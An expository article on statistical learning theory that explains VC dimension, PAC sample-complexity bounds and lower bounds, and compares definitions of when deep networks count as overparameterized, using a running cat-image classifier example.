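# Overparameterized learning: why deep networks are trained with fewer examples than VC theory requires

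## How many examples does a learning guarantee require?

Overparameterized learning is machine learning with a model so flexible, and so few examples relative to that flexibility, that classical statistical learning theory cannot guarantee good predictions on new data. The usual example is a deep network, a layered model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers tune until the model gives the right outputs on the examples. Statistical learning theory measures the flexibility of a family of prediction rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The theory's central result is a sample size, relative to the VC dimension, above which a rule that does well on the examples will almost certainly do well on new cases too.

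Deep networks often do well on new cases without any such guarantee. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) wrote that making a model easier to train by giving it a great many parameters would have seemed "completely foolish" from the classical point of view. Judging how far practice has departed from the theory requires knowing the classical sample sizes and the conditions under which they hold.

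Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted the core results of the theory by July 1966 and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Valiant, working in computer science, asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) which classes of rules a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). They showed that, leaving computing time aside, the VC dimension determines which classes are learnable in Valiant's sense.

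### The learning problem

Suppose a program has to decide whether a picture shows a cat. Each picture is a 28 by 28 grid of grayscale pixels, or 784 numbers, and its label is "cat" or "no cat". Pictures and their labels follow an unknown probability distribution D. The training set consists of n labeled pictures drawn independently from D.

The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all functions the program could learn. One simple choice is the class of linear rules, which multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the total exceeds a threshold. Every choice of 784 weights and one threshold gives a function in H. Another choice is the set of all functions that a neural network with a fixed architecture can compute.

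The training loss of a function f in H, written L̂(f), is the share of the n training pictures that f gets wrong. Its population loss, L(f), is the probability that f gets a new picture from D wrong. The difference L(f) − L̂(f) is the generalization gap. Only the population loss matters to a user, but the learner can't compute it, so the obvious strategy is to choose a function in H with the lowest training loss. This is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM.

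ERM can fail badly, for example when H contains every function from pictures to labels. One of those functions gives the right answer on each of the n training pictures and answers "no cat" to everything else. Its training loss is zero, so ERM can choose it, but if half of all pictures show cats, it gets about half of the new ones wrong.

For a single function fixed before anyone collects data, the training loss is an average over n independent draws, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the population loss as n grows. But ERM picks its function after looking at the data, and as Bartlett and colleagues point out, this makes the training loss of the chosen function a biased estimate of its population loss. Similarly, if you toss 1,024 fair coins ten times each, on average one of them comes up heads every time, but that coin still has only a 50% chance of heads on its next toss.

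### A class with finitely many functions

If H is finite, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough to offset the effect of choosing a function based on the training data. We first assume that some function in H has zero population loss, which is called the realizable case. ERM then always finds a function with zero training loss, and it can fail only by choosing one with high population loss.

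Let a function count as bad if its population loss is greater than some tolerance ε. A bad function gets a random picture right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all n independent training pictures right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them survives the training set is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), hence at most |H|·e^(−εn). To push this below a small number δ, it is enough to have

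n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk the user will accept of drawing an unrepresentative training set, such as one in which all the cats happen to be black. No sample size removes that risk entirely. The framework is therefore called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

If H holds a million rules and the user wants at most 5% errors (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), then ln|H| is 13.8, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and 369 labeled pictures are enough. A class of a trillion rules needs only 645, because the size of H enters through its logarithm. Confidence also enters through a logarithm, so for the million rules, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises 369 to 553. Accuracy has a larger effect, and reducing ε to 0.01 instead raises 369 to 1,843.

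The formula also applies to linear rules run on a computer, because storing parameters with finite precision makes any class finite. With 785 parameters of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^25,120 linear rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 17,400, so about 348,000 pictures suffice for the same ε and δ. At 64 bits per parameter, the number of pictures given by the formula doubles, although the extra digits change hardly any answers. Counting functions is therefore a flawed way to measure flexibility.

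### When no function in the class is perfect

The realizable assumption is strong. There may be no linear rule on 784 pixels that recognizes every cat, and two people may label the same blurred picture differently. The agnostic case drops this assumption. The labels can be arbitrary, and the learner's error must be within ε of the error of the best function in H. If the best linear rule errs on 20% of pictures, success at ε = 0.05 means an error of at most 25%.

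Zero training loss no longer singles out the good functions, so the argument needs a stronger tool. A class has uniform convergence if, for large enough n, the training loss of every function in H is close to its population loss, all at once, with high probability. ERM is then safe. Write f̂ for the function that ERM returns and f* for the best function in H, and suppose no training loss is off by more than ε. Then

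L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f*) + ε ≤ L(f*) + 2ε.

The outer two steps use uniform convergence and the middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss.

For a finite class, uniform convergence again follows from the union bound, this time combined with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n bounded independent quantities is likely to be from its mean. For one fixed function, the chance of a deviation above ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). Summing this bound over H, with ε halved to allow for the 2ε above, shows that n ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples suffice. The class of a million rules, which needed 369 pictures in the realizable case, now needs about 15,300.

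Most of that increase comes from squaring ε. A single mistake is enough to distinguish a rule with a 5% error rate from a perfect rule, and that mistake takes about 1/ε = 20 pictures to appear. Distinguishing a 25% error rate from a 20% one is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

Infinite classes can be learnable too. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what "medium build" means for men from a list of heights, weights and verdicts. The true concept is one of infinitely many rectangles, with weight between 150 and 185 pounds and height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the only errors are in the margin between the two. Four strips can be drawn along the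 inner sides of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. If the training set has a point in every strip, the margin has a total probability below ε. The chance that some strip stays empty is at most 4e^(−εn/4), so (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough. This bound does not include the logarithm of the number of rectangles, which would be infinite. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it gives 480 examples.

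This works because, on any finite set of points, most rectangles give the same labels as many others. The guarantee depends on how many different ways a class can label n given inputs. With two possible labels, there are 2ⁿ possible labelings, and a rich class can produce all of them. H shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

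Two small classes make the definition concrete:

- Intervals. Reduce each picture to a single number, its average brightness, and let a rule answer "cat" when the brightness lies between a and b. Given two pictures of different brightness, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each picture some interval contains it alone. So the class shatters the pair. With three pictures, no interval can contain the darkest and the brightest and leave out the one in between. Hence d = 2.
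- Half-planes. Describe each picture by two numbers, so that it becomes a point in the plane, and let a rule draw a straight line and answer "cat" on one side of it. Three points that do not lie on a line cause no difficulty, since a line can cut off any one of them or leave all three on the same side. Four points always do. Either one of them lies within the triangle of the other three, and no line separates it from them, or the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line puts one diagonal pair on one side and the other pair on the opposite side. Hence d = 3.

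A class has d ≥ 3 if it shatters at least one set of three inputs. Half-planes meet this condition even though they cannot shatter three points on a line. To show that d < 4, one must prove that the class shatters no set of four inputs.

Half-spaces (the linear rules) in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1, so the linear rules on 784 pixels have d = 785, the same as their number of parameters. The two numbers often match, but not always. The rules on a single number x that answer "cat" when sin(θx) is positive have one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labeling of suitably placed points. A finite class H can shatter at most log₂|H| inputs, so d is at most log₂|H| and may be far smaller. For example, storing the parameters of the linear rules with more digits of precision increases |H| but doesn't raise d above 785.

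### From the VC dimension to a sample size

The step from shattering to sample size rests on a fact about counting that most textbooks call the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Let m(n) be the largest number of answer sheets that H can produce on any n inputs. As long as n ≤ d, this number is 2ⁿ. One might expect that just past d it would fall a little short of 2ⁿ and keep growing exponentially. It does not. If d is finite, then for every n

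m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways of choosing i items from n, and for n larger than d the sum is at most (en/d)^d. Growth is exponential up to d and polynomial afterwards. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the same dichotomy with a slightly looser polynomial. For intervals the lemma is exact: on 10 pictures they produce 56 answer sheets out of a possible 1,024, and on 100 pictures 5,051 out of about 10³⁰.

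So the natural logarithm of the number of effectively different functions is at most d·ln(en/d), and this can stand in for ln|H| in the union bound. The replacement needs some care, because the population loss depends on all pictures and not only on the n in the training set. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second sample of n fresh examples. If some function in H has a training loss more than ε away from its population loss, then with probability at least one half its loss on the fresh sample differs from its training loss by ε/2 or more (this step needs n ≥ 2/ε²). It is therefore enough to bound the chance that the two samples disagree, and they contain only 2n pictures between them, on which H produces at most m(2n) answer sheets. For any single answer sheet, the disagreement is just a matter of how its errors happen to fall between the two halves, and a random shuffle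 makes the halves differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). The union bound now runs over answer sheets:

Pr[some f in H has |L̂(f) − L(f)| > ε] ≤ 4·m(2n)·e^(−ε²n/8).

If d is finite, m(2n) grows like a power of n, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than m(2n) grows and the right-hand side goes to zero. If d is infinite, m(2n) is 2^(2n), which is too large for the exponential factor to offset at any n, so the bound guarantees nothing.

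The right side of the inequality does not depend on the distribution D, but its constants are far from tight. For the linear rules on 784 pixels, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the inequality requires about 31 million pictures.

### The sample sizes

Later work brought these numbers down, and in terms of order of magnitude the matter is closed. In the agnostic case, a sample of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

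is sufficient, and ERM achieves it. The logarithm of n that the Sauer–Shelah lemma brings in disappears under a finer analysis, the chaining technique, which Michel Talagrand applied to this problem in 1994. Turned around, the formula gives the size of the generalization gap for a given n: with a constant factor left out, Bartlett and colleagues put the worst-case gap at √(d/n). A hundred examples per unit of VC dimension leave a gap of order 0.1, and a gap of order 0.01 takes ten thousand per unit.

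In the realizable case, the bound again divides by ε instead of ε². Blumer and colleagues proved that any algorithm that returns a function in H with zero training loss succeeds once n reaches the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε). For the linear picture rules at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about a million examples, three times the 348,000 from counting 32-bit rules. The VC bound can therefore be larger than the counting bound when H has few functions, but it is smaller when H is large for its VC dimension. For example, if every pixel is either black or white, there are at least 2^306,936 distinct linear rules on 784 pixels. Counting them gives a bound of about 4.3 million examples, while the VC bound is still about a million. With k pixels, the counting bound grows like k² and the VC bound grows like k.

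For decades a factor of ln(1/ε) separated this upper bound from the best lower bounds, which are of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke (2016), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap by constructing an algorithm for which a sample of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

suffices in the realizable case. For the linear picture rules that expression equals about 15,800, before the constant factor. The algorithm trains many functions, each with zero loss on a different but heavily overlapping part of the training set, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke built on an idea of Hans Simon. Suppose one function has already made its mistakes, and a second function fits a separate batch of examples perfectly. That batch probably contains some of the pictures on which the first function errs, and the second function got those right, so the two seldom err on the same new picture. A vote goes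 wrong only when many of its members err together.

ERM does not always reach this rate, and neither does any other algorithm that must output a member of H. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) notes that Hanneke's learner can output a rule outside H. For example, a majority vote of linear rules is usually not linear. According to *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), bagging also attains the optimal rate. This heuristic, twenty years older than Hanneke's algorithm, trains on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of the results. The rates differ only by a logarithmic factor, ln(1/ε), which is about 3 at ε = 0.05, so the difference hardly matters when judging whether a training set is large enough for a deep network.

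Image classification arguably falls between the two cases. If a picture is sharp enough, whether it shows a cat may be a fixed function of the picture, but one that lies outside H. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, with medical scans as their motivating example. The required sample size depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If K is finite, a sample of order K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε suffices for fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm that achieves this combines ERM with memorization of the training labels. If K is infinite, as for linear rules on real-valued pixels, the sample size again grows as 1/ε². For every d, there is also a class of VC dimension d that needs the full agnostic sample size even though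 the labels contain no noise.

### The fundamental theorem

For yes-or-no classification, with the error rate as the loss, the following statements about a class H are either all true or all false (a mild technical condition aside):

- The VC dimension of H is finite.
- H has uniform convergence.
- ERM learns H in the agnostic case.
- Some algorithm learns H in the realizable case.

This equivalence is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Surprisingly, the last statement implies the others. If some algorithm can learn H whenever H contains a perfect hypothesis, then, given enough examples, training loss is a reliable estimate of true loss for every hypothesis in H at once, which seems much harder to achieve. A better algorithm can reduce computing time and cut the number of examples needed by constant or logarithmic factors, but it cannot learn a class that ERM fails to learn.

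Another consequence, which Blumer and colleagues pointed out, is that no learnable class requires a sample that grows exponentially in 1/ε in the realizable case. For fixed d and δ, either a sample of order at most (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) is enough to learn H, or no sample size is enough.

The theorem extends to predicting a number under the usual losses, but not to every learning problem. In more general settings, algorithms can solve some problems for which uniform convergence fails.

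### What the guarantee quantifies over

Hanneke defines the required n as the smallest number of examples with which a single learning algorithm can guarantee population loss at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee must hold for every distribution D and every target function in H, including the ones that are worst for that algorithm.

Valiant used an urn of marbles to explain why a single n can work for every distribution. Suppose the marbles come in S types, in unknown proportions, and we want a sample in which the missing types make up at most 1% of the urn. About 200·(S + 4.6) draws are enough with 99% confidence, whatever the proportions. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. A type missing from so large a sample is almost certainly rare, so it will seldom turn up later either. Similarly, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, so whatever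 the learner missed in training will add little to its test error. The guarantee assumes nothing else about D, but it does not apply if the training pictures come from one camera and the new ones from another, or if the examples are not independent.

The requirement that n suffice for every function in H is just as strong. The class of all convex polygons in the plane has infinite VC dimension, because any labeling of points on a circle can be produced by some polygon, so no fixed n works for the whole class. Blumer and colleagues showed that the class becomes learnable if the sample size can grow with the number of sides of the true polygon. The simpler functions in a class with infinite VC dimension may therefore still be easy to learn.

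Finally, the sufficient sample sizes for ERM do not depend on how the algorithm searches H. Uniform convergence covers every function in H, including those that no sensible procedure would return. The bound of Blumer and colleagues holds for any algorithm that fits the training set from within H, even one that deliberately looks for the worst function with zero training loss. These formulas therefore give the same n for the cat classifier whether or not the training procedure favors smooth, simple rules. They also give the same n if the pictures are television static with labels from an arbitrary member of H.

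## When is a learning problem overparameterized?

The sample sizes of Blumer and colleagues and of Hanneke are sufficient for learning to succeed on every distribution that a function in H labels correctly. To call a training set too small, one also needs a lower bound, a number of examples below which no algorithm can guarantee this. The standard proof of such a bound constructs a learning problem in which an algorithm can do no better than guess on most test examples.

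### Random labels on a shattered set

Let H have VC dimension d, and let D be the uniform distribution on d pictures that H shatters. A fair coin toss decides the label of each picture. Because H shatters the set, some function in H agrees with all the labels, so this is the realizable case however the coins land. The learner receives n labeled draws from D.

Some pictures come up several times in the draws and others never. A given picture is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − 1/d)ⁿ. Its label came from its own toss, so the labels in the training set contain no information about it, and every learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2. A learner can avoid mistakes on the pictures it has seen by memorizing their labels. The expected population loss of any learner is therefore at least

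(1/2)·(1 − 1/d)ⁿ,

and a learner that only memorizes achieves exactly this. For large d the expression is close to (1/2)·e^(−n/d). It is about 0.30 when n = d/2 and 0.18 when n = d, and it falls to 0.05 at about n = 2.3d.

These figures are averages over both the coin tosses and the draws. If a learner's loss averages 0.30 over all 2^d labelings, then its expected loss is at least 0.30 on at least one labeling. Since loss never exceeds 1, the learner's loss on that labeling must be above 0.05 for at least 26% of training sets, so it can't have a loss of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence.

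A short proof in *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) turns the argument into a minimum sample size. A learner with n examples knows at most n of the d labels and guesses half of the others correctly, so its expected accuracy is at most 1/2 + n/(2d). A learner whose accuracy is at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ has an expected accuracy of at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). Putting the two together gives

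n ≥ (2(1 − ε)(1 − δ) − 1)·d.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the minimum n is about 0.88d. Linear rules on 784 pixels have d = 785, so they need at least 692 pictures. If d is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, so no n is enough.

### Rare pictures and unreliable labels

Some distributions require more examples than the uniform distribution, which requires only 3.9d for an expected loss of 1% and 6.2d for 0.1%. The sufficient sample sizes grow like d/ε, and under a skewed distribution the required number does too. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2016) uses a skewed distribution to analyze both ordinary examples and examples in the form of quantum states.

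Their construction takes a shattered set of d + 1 pictures. One common picture has probability 1 − 4ε, and its label is always "no cat". The other d pictures are rare and share the remaining probability of 4ε equally, and their labels are random. Most examples show the common picture and teach the learner nothing. But to get its loss down to ε, the learner has to label at least three quarters of the rare pictures correctly. Each draw shows a particular rare picture with probability only 4ε/d, so the expected loss is about

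4ε · (1/2) · e^(−4εn/d),

which stays above ε until n reaches about 0.17·d/ε. That means 17d examples for a loss of 1%, and 173d for 0.1%.

Arunachalam and de Wolf prove the bound by counting information. A learner that labels most of the rare pictures correctly must have acquired a number of bits proportional to d. One example provides 4ε bits on average, because it shows a rare picture with probability 4ε, and n examples provide at most n times as much. So n must be at least of order d/ε. When δ is fixed, Hanneke's algorithm matches this bound up to a constant factor.

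Unreliable labels further increase the number of examples needed. In this version, all d shattered pictures are equally common and each has a hidden correct label, but the training label matches it only with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 60% for ε = 0.05. Each example then provides information of order ε², so the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples. Arunachalam and de Wolf also quote Jean-Yves Audibert's result that, for every learner, there is a distribution on which its expected loss exceeds that of the best function in H by at least (1/6)·√(d/n). With ten examples per unit of VC dimension, this excess is still at least 5 percentage points.

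All these bounds depend on H only through d, as do the sharper ones in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016). The worst-case distribution can put all its probability on a single shattered set, so the behavior of H on other inputs doesn't matter. Neural networks, linear rules and decision trees with the same VC dimension therefore have the same lower bound.

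### Every learner fails somewhere, but not in the same place

The lower bound implies that for each learner there is some distribution on which it does badly. That distribution can differ from learner to learner, and it need not be the one a user actually faces.

Suppose two learners memorize the training labels, but one calls every unseen picture "cat" and the other calls every unseen picture "no cat". When n = d/2, both have a loss of 0.30 averaged over all labelings of the d pictures. If every picture happens to show a cat, the first learner makes no mistakes, while the second gets every unseen picture wrong and has a loss of 0.61.

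If the training pictures are fixed and m of them are distinct, they can be labeled in 2^m ways, so a deterministic learner can return at most 2^m different functions. It can therefore be exactly right on at most 2^m of the 2^d labelings. For the linear picture rules with 392 examples, that is at most one labeling in 2^393. A learner succeeds if the labelings that occur in practice are among the few that it gets right.

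Real labels are not random. If a photograph shows a cat, a slightly darker copy also shows a cat, and a learner that assumes this will do far better than the lower bound. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it is not evidence that a particular network will fail on a particular collection of photographs.

### Four definitions

Researchers use the word "overparameterized" in several ways. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, found no formal definition that everyone accepts. They listed three common ones and proposed their own:

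- Parameter count. The model has many more independently adjustable parameters than there are examples.
- Arbitrary fitting. For some m much larger than n, H contains a function for every labeling of any m distinct inputs.
- VC comparison. The VC dimension d is much larger than n.
- Non-learnability. From n examples, no algorithm learns well on average over a stated collection of distributions.

The definitions based on parameter count, arbitrary fitting and VC dimension all use the phrase "much larger" without giving a number. The definition based on non-learnability is exact. It uses a finite collection of distributions, each labeled perfectly by some function in H. An algorithm (α, β, n)-learns the collection if, given n examples from a distribution chosen uniformly at random from the collection, it outputs a function with population loss below α with probability at least 1 − β. If no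 algorithm can do this, H and the collection form an (α, β, n)-overparameterized setting.

α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and β is the share of attempts that may fail, where each attempt randomly chooses a distribution and then draws a training set from it. The two numbers resemble ε and δ in PAC learning, but a PAC learner has to succeed on every distribution, whereas this learner may fail badly on a few as long as it succeeds on most. Proving that no algorithm meets this looser standard is harder, but the result is stronger. Gastpar and colleagues average over distributions because they wanted to show that certain generalization bounds fail on many distributions, not just one.

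Overparameterization is severe when α and β are high. For the linear picture rules, suppose the collection has one distribution for each possible labeling of a shattered set of 785 pictures, uniform over the labeled pictures. With n = 392, any learner's loss is close to 0.30 on nearly every attempt and falls below 0.25 less than once in a thousand attempts. The setting is therefore (0.25, 0.99, 392)-overparameterized.

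### How the definitions are related

A class that can label m inputs in every possible way has VC dimension d ≥ m. But a large VC dimension does not guarantee that the class can fit arbitrary labels on a given set of inputs, because it requires only one shattered set of that size. For example, the linear picture rules have d = 785 but cannot shatter three pictures that lie on a line.

Neural networks with many parameters usually have a large VC dimension. A 1994 theorem by Wolfgang Maass, cited by Gastpar and colleagues, shows that under mild assumptions, any network with at least three layers has a VC dimension at least proportional to its number of connections. Maass proved this for networks with binary inputs and units that output one of two values. Similar lower bounds hold for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise.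 However, some architectures have many parameters but a small VC dimension.

A large VC dimension d implies that a problem is not learnable if the collection of possible distributions consists of the uniform distributions on a shattered set of d pictures, with every possible labeling. If the labeling is chosen at random and the n training examples include m distinct pictures, the labels of the other d − m pictures are independent fair coin tosses. The loss is then at least (d − m)/(2d) with probability at least one half, and this bound is at least 25% when n is at most d/2. For a different collection of distributions, a problem can be learnable even when the VC dimension is large.

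The algorithm in the non-learnability definition may return any function, in H or not, so H affects learnability only by limiting which distributions the collection may contain. For example, suppose the collection consists of tasks that a linear rule can solve, and we replace the class of linear rules with a billion-parameter network that can compute every linear rule and much else. If the collection stays the same, the problem is exactly as learnable as before. It becomes harder only if the collection grows to include the more complicated labelings that the network can produce.

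When people call a network overparameterized without naming a collection H, the natural reading is that H contains every function the network can represent. The network is then overparameterized if H is so rich relative to n that no algorithm can guarantee to learn every function in it. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorthand "no uniform convergence" for this. For yes-or-no classification, the fundamental theorem makes this failure of learning nearly interchangeable with the failure of uniform convergence. The sample sizes still differ in the realizable case, where learning takes on the order of d/ε examples and uniform convergence takes on the order of d/ε².

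### Cases on which the definitions disagree

The sine rules, which answer "cat" when sin(θx) is positive and "no cat" otherwise, have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because they can fit any labels on any number of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The required θ is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the label of 0.1 is "no cat", 100 if the label of 0.01 is "no cat", and so on. For example, the labels "cat", "no cat", "cat" on the first three inputs give θ = 101π. The sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive, as required.

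This class is never overparameterized by parameter count once n is at least 1, but it always is by the VC comparison, which gives the right answer here. If we draw x uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick θ at random from a very wide range, the labels of any n + 1 inputs behave almost exactly like independent coin tosses, so every learner's loss is close to 50%, however large n is. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares learning a class of infinite VC dimension to the situation David Hume described, in which the past gives no grounds for predicting that the next raven will be black.

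The digits of θ encode the labels, so θ needs more precision as n grows. If a computer stores θ in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 rules, and d is at most 32. If θ can be any real number, d is infinite even though the sine rules have only one parameter. The number of parameters can therefore badly understate a class's complexity, though the class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) call it a "tempting" measure.

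**Many redundant parameters.** The opposite error occurs with deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product, so these networks compute the same functions as a single matrix. For example, inserting ten layers of 1,000 units each between the pixels and the answer in the linear picture rules raises the number of parameters from 785 to about 9.8 million. The network can still compute only linear rules, so d is still 785.

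With 100,000 training pictures, the network has 98 parameters per example but 127 examples per unit of VC dimension, so it is overparameterized only by parameter count. The extra layers may change which linear rule training finds, but the VC guarantee covers every linear rule.

Gastpar and colleagues ask what happens if a class can produce every labeling except one. Intuitively, the class is still overparameterized, but arbitrary fitting and the VC comparison both require every labeling of some set. Suppose there are only 1,000 pictures, and H contains all but one of their 2^1,000 labelings. H no longer shatters the full set, but it still shatters every set of 999 pictures, since each labeling of the 999 extends to the last picture in two ways and at most one of these is missing. So d only falls from 1,000 to 999, which hardly changes whether H counts as overparameterized.

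The problem is more serious if many labelings are missing. Suppose H contains the labelings with at most 500 cats among the 1,000 pictures. These are just over half of all labelings, but d is only 500, because no function in H labels 501 pictures "cat". If we draw 600 examples, n is larger than d, so the problem does not count as overparameterized under the VC comparison. But about 549 pictures are missing from the training set, and for a random labeling from H their labels are still close to coin tosses. Every learner therefore gets more than a quarter of all pictures wrong on average. The non-learnability definition handles this case correctly because it depends on how often functions that agree on the training set disagree elsewhere, not on whether H contains every labeling.

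Suppose an app receives only 1,000 different photographs, all equally often, and the training set consists of 500 random draws from them. A large network can label the 1,000 photographs in any way, so it is overparameterized by parameter count, by its ability to fit arbitrary labels, and by the VC comparison. About 393 photographs appear in the training set and about 607 do not. If the labels are random, every learner's expected loss is 0.30. If the labels record whether the photograph shows a cat, a learner that can recognize cats may label nearly all of the 607 unseen photographs correctly.

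Both versions use the same network, pictures and sample size, and differ only in their labels. The setting is overparameterized in the non-learnability sense if we consider all possible labelings, but it may not be if we consider only labelings that people would give to photographs.

With 5,000 draws instead of 500, fewer than 1% of the photographs are missing from the training set, so memorization alone brings the expected loss down to about 0.3%, even for random labels. If the network's VC dimension is a million, the problem still counts as overparameterized by the VC comparison, since 5,000 is far less than a million. But when only these 1,000 photographs can occur, shattered sets larger than 1,000 don't matter. The VC dimension is a worst case over all possible inputs, so it can greatly overstate the difficulty when few different inputs occur.

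### Interpolation and overfitting

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a common situation in modern systems, where the number of parameters exceeds the number of samples and training can interpolate and still generalize. These are three separate facts, but they are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

A function interpolates a training set if it makes no errors on the examples, and this can happen with any n. If the true concept is a rectangle, the smallest-rectangle learner for "medium build" fits its examples exactly whether it gets ten or a million. The VC dimension of rectangles is 4, so with a million examples this learner interpolates even though the problem is far from overparameterized.

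*Are all models wrong?* (2025) defines the interpolation capacity of a class under a given distribution as the largest n for which, with probability one, some function in the class fits a sample of n examples exactly. For linear rules on 784 real-valued pixels with coin-toss labels, the interpolation capacity is 785, the same as the VC dimension d. If a linear rule generates the labels instead, the interpolation capacity is infinite, because that rule fits a sample of any size. The VC dimension is still 785. So one can't tell much about a model's flexibility from a perfect fit to its training set without also knowing how hard the labels were to fit.

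A model can also be overparameterized without interpolating. An engineer may stop training early, or add a penalty that keeps the parameters small, so that some training errors remain. The network can still compute the same class of functions, so n is still far below d.

A learned function overfits when it does much worse on new draws than on the training set. Overfitting is an outcome on an actual distribution, whereas overparameterization means that no guarantee covers all distributions. An overparameterized network need not overfit, and a model with more examples than parameters may do so. For example, if 1,570 pictures have random labels, there are two examples for every parameter of a linear rule. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that a linear rule can still fit all the labels with probability 1/2, provided the pictures are in general position. A rule that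 fits them all has zero training loss and a population loss of 50%.

*Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) also distinguishes overfitting from interpolation. It trains a linear output layer on fixed features to compute a − b modulo 97, using 3,763 examples and varying the ratio of the model's capacity to the number of examples. For random features, earlier theory predicts that a higher ratio delays generalization but does not prevent it, an effect known as grokking. With the structured features in this experiment, the best accuracy on held-out examples instead falls steadily as the ratio rises, to 6.6% at a ratio of about 1.7, compared with 1% for random guessing.

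The decline begins before the model has enough capacity to interpolate, so interpolation cannot be the cause. The paper also rules out overparameterization itself. The decline depends on how many of the features are active and how strongly the training penalty shrinks the ones the task needs. More training cannot remove the error, because it remains even at the solution to which training converges. The experiment covers only one small arithmetic task, but it shows that the ratio of capacity to examples does not by itself determine whether a model will overfit.

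### The same network can be on either side

"Overparameterized network" is shorthand, because whether a network is overparameterized also depends on the rest of the learning problem, including the number of examples. The linear picture rules are overparameterized with 392 examples but not with a million, which is enough for 5% error with 99% confidence in the realizable case. More examples can't make learning harder, because an algorithm can ignore the extra ones. So for a fixed class, collection, α and β, if the setting stops being overparameterized at some n, it is not overparameterized at any larger n.

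The same network can have different hypothesis classes, depending on which parameters are trained. Engineers often take a network trained on a large set of images and adapt it to a new task with, say, 100,000 examples. If they adjust all its parameters, H is the full set of functions that the architecture can compute, and d may be in the millions. If they freeze everything except a final layer with 1,000 inputs, H consists of linear rules on 1,000 numbers, and d is 1,001. The first problem is overparameterized, while the second has enough examples for VC theory. This holds only if the frozen layers were not trained on the new examples. Otherwise the choice of those layers depends on the data, and the true hypothesis class is larger.

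### More examples than the VC dimension, but not enough

Because the definitions use the phrase "much larger", they leave a wide middle ground in which n exceeds d but the guarantee is still too weak to be useful. The bounds above show how wide it is. In the realizable case, when n ≥ d, every learner has an expected loss of at least about 0.18·d/n on a skewed distribution that gives the rare pictures a total probability of d/n. With unreliable labels, Audibert's lower bound of (1/6)·√(d/n) applies. For large d, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives an upper bound on the loss of any function with zero training error.

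| Examples per unit of VC dimension (n/d) | Loss that some distribution forces, reliable labels | Excess loss that some distribution forces, unreliable labels | Loss guaranteed by Blumer and colleagues, reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 12% | no guarantee |
| 10 | 1.8% | 5.3% | no guarantee |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.018% | 0.5% | 6% |

The formula of Blumer and colleagues guarantees better accuracy than coin tossing only once n is about 75 times d. This ratio is large partly because the constants are loose, and the best algorithms need fewer examples. But some loss is unavoidable. With ten examples per unit of VC dimension and unreliable labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to come within 5 percentage points of the best function in H.

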